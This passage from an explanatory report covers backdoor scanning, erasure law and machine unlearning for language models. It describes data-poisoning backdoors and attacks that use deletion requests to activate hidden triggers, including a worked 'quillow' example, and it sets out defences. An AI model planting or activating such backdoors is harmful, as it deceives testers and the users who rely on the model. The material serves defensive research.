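| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 billion to 9 billion | Related topics ranked well above chance in all 8 | Gives no verdict |

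These rates come from different sets of models, so they don't show which method is best. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models that Microsoft tested.

### Using a scan in practice

Even a low false-alarm rate creates work for a company that updates its model often. If it released 30 versions a week and scanned each with CodeScan, a 7.4% rate would produce about two false alarms a week for every type of flaw it checked. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes to catch a poisoned model, but clearing a clean one could take the full six hours the researchers allowed, which is longer than Cursor's five-hour release cycle. The company could instead scan one version a week and keep the previous version ready in case the scan flags a flaw.

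When a scan recovers part of a trigger, the developer can also search the stored training data for that string. If it appears in 250 sessions, the provenance records should show which accounts sent them, what else those accounts contributed and which models were trained on the sessions.

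## Removing a person's data after training

Removing a person's data can mean leaving it out of the next training run, deleting the stored copy, or unlearning, which means changing an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. A developer may do any of these after tracing poisoned sessions to an account, or when an honest user asks for their chats to be erased.

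| Action | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the data from future training | Later models don't learn from it | The stored copy and existing models |
| Delete the stored copy | Nobody can leak that copy or train on it again | Existing models, and any copies elsewhere |
| Unlearn the data | An existing model loses what it learned, if the method works | The stored copy, and earlier versions of the model |

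Companies mostly promise the first two. Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations for future training, and OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions. Neither promise covers what a model has already learned.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it for its original purpose or has processed it unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay. The right applies to stored chats that identify someone, but it is less clear when the right applies to a model trained on those chats. Velli (2024) notes that erasing data from AI models may be technically complex.

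The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considered when a model counts as anonymous in an opinion for the Irish regulator (EDPB, 2024). If a model is anonymous, the model itself falls outside the GDPR. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to judge each case, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract people's data from the model.

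According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, if a company broke the GDPR's basic rules while developing a model, regulators may fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model. These powers are for correcting unlawful training and don't give every user a right to have a model retrained on request. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Ever, a cloud storage app, delete its users' data and the models it had trained on that data.

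The EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for a company that can identify the people in it and anonymous for an independent recipient that can't. The recipient might then have no duty to delete anything and could train on the data. A contractor that works on the company's instructions wouldn't get this exemption.

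Companies also struggle with ordinary deletion. Redgate's *It's 2026. Why are databases still failing GDPR compliance audits?* (2026) describes an EDPB review in which 32 authorities looked at how 764 organisations handle erasure. Two of the most persistent problems were that organisations didn't classify their data systematically and had no automated way to delete it. Restoring a backup can also bring back data that a company has properly deleted. People may also have trouble objecting to training in the first place. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) says that Ireland's regulator found problems with Meta's objection form.

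### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it. The new model can't have learned from data it never received, so the developer can confirm the removal by checking the training records. But the developer has to have kept the rest of the training data and has to find every copy of the data to be removed.

Retraining a model is also very expensive. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes 34 days on 1,024 GPUs. No company could do that for each request. A developer that uses chats only in post-training can retrain more cheaply by saving a copy of the model from before it learned from any chats and repeating only the later stages.

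Another approach, called SISA, prepares for removal by splitting the training data into separate parts. The developer trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions. To remove someone's data, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which guarantees removal as strongly as full retraining does. If the invented assistant's million users were split into 20 groups of 50,000, removing one user would take about a twentieth of the compute needed for full retraining.

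SISA is a poor fit for large language models, though. The assistant would have to run 20 models for every answer, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the data. SISA also requires splitting the data before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the model's prediction error on the data the developer wants removed. If done carelessly, this also damages what the model learned from other data, so developers often train on some of that data at the same time. Other methods alter the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material, or train a copy to imitate the original on everything else.

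A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Certified removal requires that, for any set of possible models S,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. This resembles differential privacy, but it compares unlearning with retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, describe a version for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. It adds noise during the original training to hide small errors, keeps a running limit on the errors that build up with each removal, and retrains from scratch when the total gets too high. An update is about 1,000 times faster than retraining, and the model can absorb up to 10,000 of them first.

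The usual methods for language models have no such guarantee, so developers have to test the result. One common measure is the forgetting rate, which Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, define as

forgetting rate = 1 − accuracy on the removed data afterwards ÷ accuracy before

If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the rate is 0.5. But a higher rate isn't always better. A model retrained without one programmer's Python sessions would still write good Python, because it would have learned the language from other people's data. The right comparison is therefore with a retrained model, but the developer was trying to avoid paying for retraining.

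Language models can also retain information that they no longer output. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned certain material and trained them briefly on loosely related public text. Training on general wiki articles about Harry Potter made a model reproduce memorised passages from the books again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress a model's answers but leave the information in its internal activity. Current tests of unlearning therefore include retraining the model briefly, reading its internal activity, trying to get around its refusals, and sampling many answers to each question.

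Repeated requests cause further damage. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of unlearning in language models (not the study of coding tools with the same short title), reports that a single request often reduces a model's usefulness by much more than 3%. Even if each request reduced it by only 3%, 20 requests, which a popular chatbot could get in a minute, would leave about 54% of it (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

### Can unlearning remove poison?

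Removing poison is easier than removing a person's data in one respect, because the developer mainly needs the bad behaviour to stop. But Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that none of the eight unlearning methods they tested worked as well as retraining, even when the exact set of poisoned examples was supplied.

They tested an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the main tests, poison made up 1.5% of the training data, or about 375 of the 25,000 reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training's compute. No method completely removed the backdoor from GPT-2, and one lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews by 10%.

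Results depended heavily on the type of poison. In one test, 750 poisoned images were meant to make the image classifier worse in general.

| Treatment | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| More training on the clean data | 87.7% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0%, no better than guessing |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

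Further training on clean data recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy here, but it usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. *MUBox* (2025), which tested the same type of image classifier, also found that success varied with the kind of attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and checked both on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more updates. They also move it in a direction that clean data hardly affects.

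The study also casts doubt on how developers check whether unlearning has worked. The researchers added a different random pattern to each of a set of training examples and recorded the patterns. After unlearning, the model still responded more to those patterns than to new ones, even when a standard membership test suggested that the data was gone.

A newer study of larger language models is more encouraging. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models of about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors that made it do things like switch to French, write in capitals or produce a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the examples and followed by the normal continuation. Twenty parameter updates were largely enough to suppress the targeted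 backdoor, measured with one attempt on each of 1,000 prompts.

Clean text without the trigger had no effect after the same number of updates, so a developer who uses this method needs to know the trigger. Recovering even part of it with a scanner is therefore very useful.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoor without finding its trigger. But all their triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings like that. An ordinary-looking trigger, such as the company name that Hu, Hu and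 colleagues used, might survive.

Full retraining can also fail if the developer has found only some of the poisoned examples, because the rest put the backdoor into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found 200, the other 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Training the model to ignore the trigger could then work better than retraining and take far less compute.

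### Deletion requests as an attack

A right to have data removed also gives attackers a way to change a model after it has passed its tests. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, and later asks the developer to remove only the cancelling examples.

Suppose the prankster who wants an assistant to rhyme whenever it sees "quillow" submits both poisoned conversations that teach this and conversations in which the word gets an ordinary answer. The two sets contradict each other, so the trained model doesn't reliably rhyme and a tester finds nothing wrong. The prankster then asks the company to remove the ordinary conversations. The more completely the company removes their influence, the less remains to counteract the poisoned conversations, and the better the backdoor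 works.

*ReVeil* (2025) describes how any user who can contribute data and request its removal could hide a backdoor in a model and activate it later. UBA-Inf, a 2024 attack, chooses the masking examples by estimating their influence on the model, which gives the attacker finer control over when the backdoor becomes active. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) tested the role of the masking data. Without it, the backdoor worked from the start. Removing the same number of random clean examples lowered the classifier's accuracy about as much as removing the masking data did, but the researchers think the backdoor became active mainly because the masking data was gone.

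A developer might try to block these attacks by inspecting the data that people ask it to remove. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) introduces an attack called UNCLEAN that is designed to get past this check. The attacker first adds a faint trigger to correctly labelled training images from several categories, so that the model links the trigger only weakly to each one. The attacker then requests the removal of unaltered images from all of these categories except the target. Unlearning them weakens the trigger's links to the other categories but leaves its link to the target. Inspecting the removal requests would not reveal the trigger, because it appears only in the earlier training data.

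Other attacks aim to damage the model or increase the computation needed for removal. In Ma, Zheng and colleagues' *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the attacker contributes examples that each condense what a model would learn from many ordinary ones. These examples improve the model until the attacker withdraws them. Unlearning examples that made up no more than 1% of the training data cut accuracy by up to 50%. Comparing hashes of the submitted and withdrawn examples doesn't reveal the attack, because the examples are identical.

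Marchant and colleagues' attack targets certified removal. The attacker, who may use fake accounts, slightly alters their own data so that removing it causes large errors and forces the developer to retrain. Suppose each request takes 1 unit of computation for the update, and retraining takes another 1,000. If the developer retrains once in 10,000 requests, those requests take 11,000 units in total. If the attacker can force retraining every 100 requests, the total rises to 110,000.

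### Do these attacks work on language models?

Most of the evidence comes from much simpler models.

| Attack | What the attacker asks to remove | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues, UBA-Inf, *ReVeil* | Data that masks the poison | Image classifiers |
| UNCLEAN | Unaltered images | Image classifiers |
| Ma and colleagues | Unusually informative data | Image classifiers |
| Marchant and colleagues | Data that is hard to unlearn | Linear models |

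The masking attack could plausibly work on a language model, because examples that contradict a backdoor weaken it. Souly and colleagues found this with the German backdoor in their 6.9-billion-parameter model. But none of these experiments shows a chatbot user hiding a backdoor this way and then activating it with a deletion request.

Chatbot companies' limited promises also make the attack less useful. If a company only excludes deleted chats from its next training run, the backdoor would first appear in a new model, which the company would presumably test before release. The attacker could get the same result by never submitting the masking data. The attack is most dangerous when a company changes a model already in use and assumes the old test results still apply.

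In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed a different kind of deletion attack, on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker works out which existing training records to remove so that the model gives wrong answers supported by convincing reasoning. The attack doesn't involve planting any poison beforehand.

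Researchers fine-tuned models of about 7 billion and 8 billion parameters to judge the sentiment of short texts, then tried to corrupt the answers to 20 chosen inputs. Removing 1% to 5% of the training data corrupted more of these answers when they chose the records deliberately than when they picked them at random. The attack was stronger when they also added a short string of text to each record in the removal request. In one model, removing 5% of the data this way succeeded three times as often as a random version of the same attack.

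An ordinary user couldn't easily carry out this attack. In the main version, the attacker can see the model and its training data, and can have up to 5% of everyone's records removed. The researchers also tested attackers without that access, who built their requests using another model and dataset. The attack still worked fairly well, but the developer in that test agreed to unlearn records that had never been in its training data. Checking requests against provenance records would have stopped that version and also caught the added strings.

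In another test, on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, carefully selected removals almost completely destroyed the model's ability to answer the targeted questions. Random removals still lowered its score on those questions by about 38%. Honest removal requests can therefore seriously damage a model if its developer uses a crude method.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that attackers could exploit this kind of side effect, and describes an attack that uses only legitimate requests, none of which mentions the subject the attacker wants to affect. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a different attack, in which the person who carries out the unlearning secretly leaves a trigger that brings the knowledge back. The attacker would have to be an employee or contractor rather than a user.

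### When removal exposes other people

Removing one person's data can make someone else's less private. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues took an image classifier, removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, and retrained it. Examples that had been safe then became vulnerable to the same attack.

This happens because a model memorises what is unusual, and what counts as unusual depends on the rest of the data. If three people have discussed the same rare illness with a chatbot and two of them have their chats removed, the third person's chat is the only one left on the subject, and a later model may be more likely to memorise its details. The experiments don't show how large this effect would be in a language model, and the effect is no reason to refuse a removal request. But a developer can't make a dataset safe by deleting the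 riskiest records once.

Removal can also reveal something about the person who asked for it. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that query a model before and after an update. If the new version is less confident about a particular record, that record was probably among those removed. SISA is also vulnerable, even though its removal is exact.

### Handling requests safely

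A developer can exclude a user's data from future training and delete the stored copy as soon as a removal request arrives. The developer can update existing models on a regular schedule to handle many requests together, but the GDPR requires personal data to be erased without undue delay, which limits the time between updates.

Batching deletion requests saves a lot of compute. If the invented assistant used SISA with 20 groups, handling 60 requests one at a time would mean retraining a group's model 60 times, which is equivalent to three full retrainings. Handling 60 requests from random users together would affect about 19 of the 20 groups, so it would take slightly less compute than one full retraining. Batching also makes it harder to work out whose data caused a change between two versions of the model.

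Users should only have to identify what they want removed. *SoK* warns that attackers can poison the text people supply with a request, and the over-unlearning attacks by Hu, Wang and colleagues depend on submitting altered data. A developer with good provenance records can look up the original sessions itself. Without such records, as with web text, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes asking the person for only a name and using the model itself to identify what it has learned about them. The developer would then need to confirm that the request came from that person.

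After each batch of removals, the developer should repeat the tests the model passed before release, including the backdoor scans. Comparing the new version with the previous one could reveal behaviour that the removed data had been masking. The developer should also check that the unlearned material doesn't return after brief retraining.

Testing could still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the developer also needs to look for linked removal requests. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists checking whether data was in the training set and monitoring the model as defences against requests that contain altered data. It lists no defence against backdoors that a removal request activates. The masking attack leaves a pattern because the attacker has to withdraw some contributions and keep others in place. For example, the developer should investigate if 25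 accounts that joined in the same week later delete only their ordinary answers about "quillow".

A sudden rise in deletion requests isn't good evidence of an attack on its own. News like the leak of ChatGPT users' images could lead thousands of honest people to delete their chats on the same day, and many would delete only the sensitive ones. The developer can grant every valid request and still protect the model by also leaving the suspicious accounts' remaining data out of training. An honest user loses nothing by this, since nobody has a right to have their chats included.
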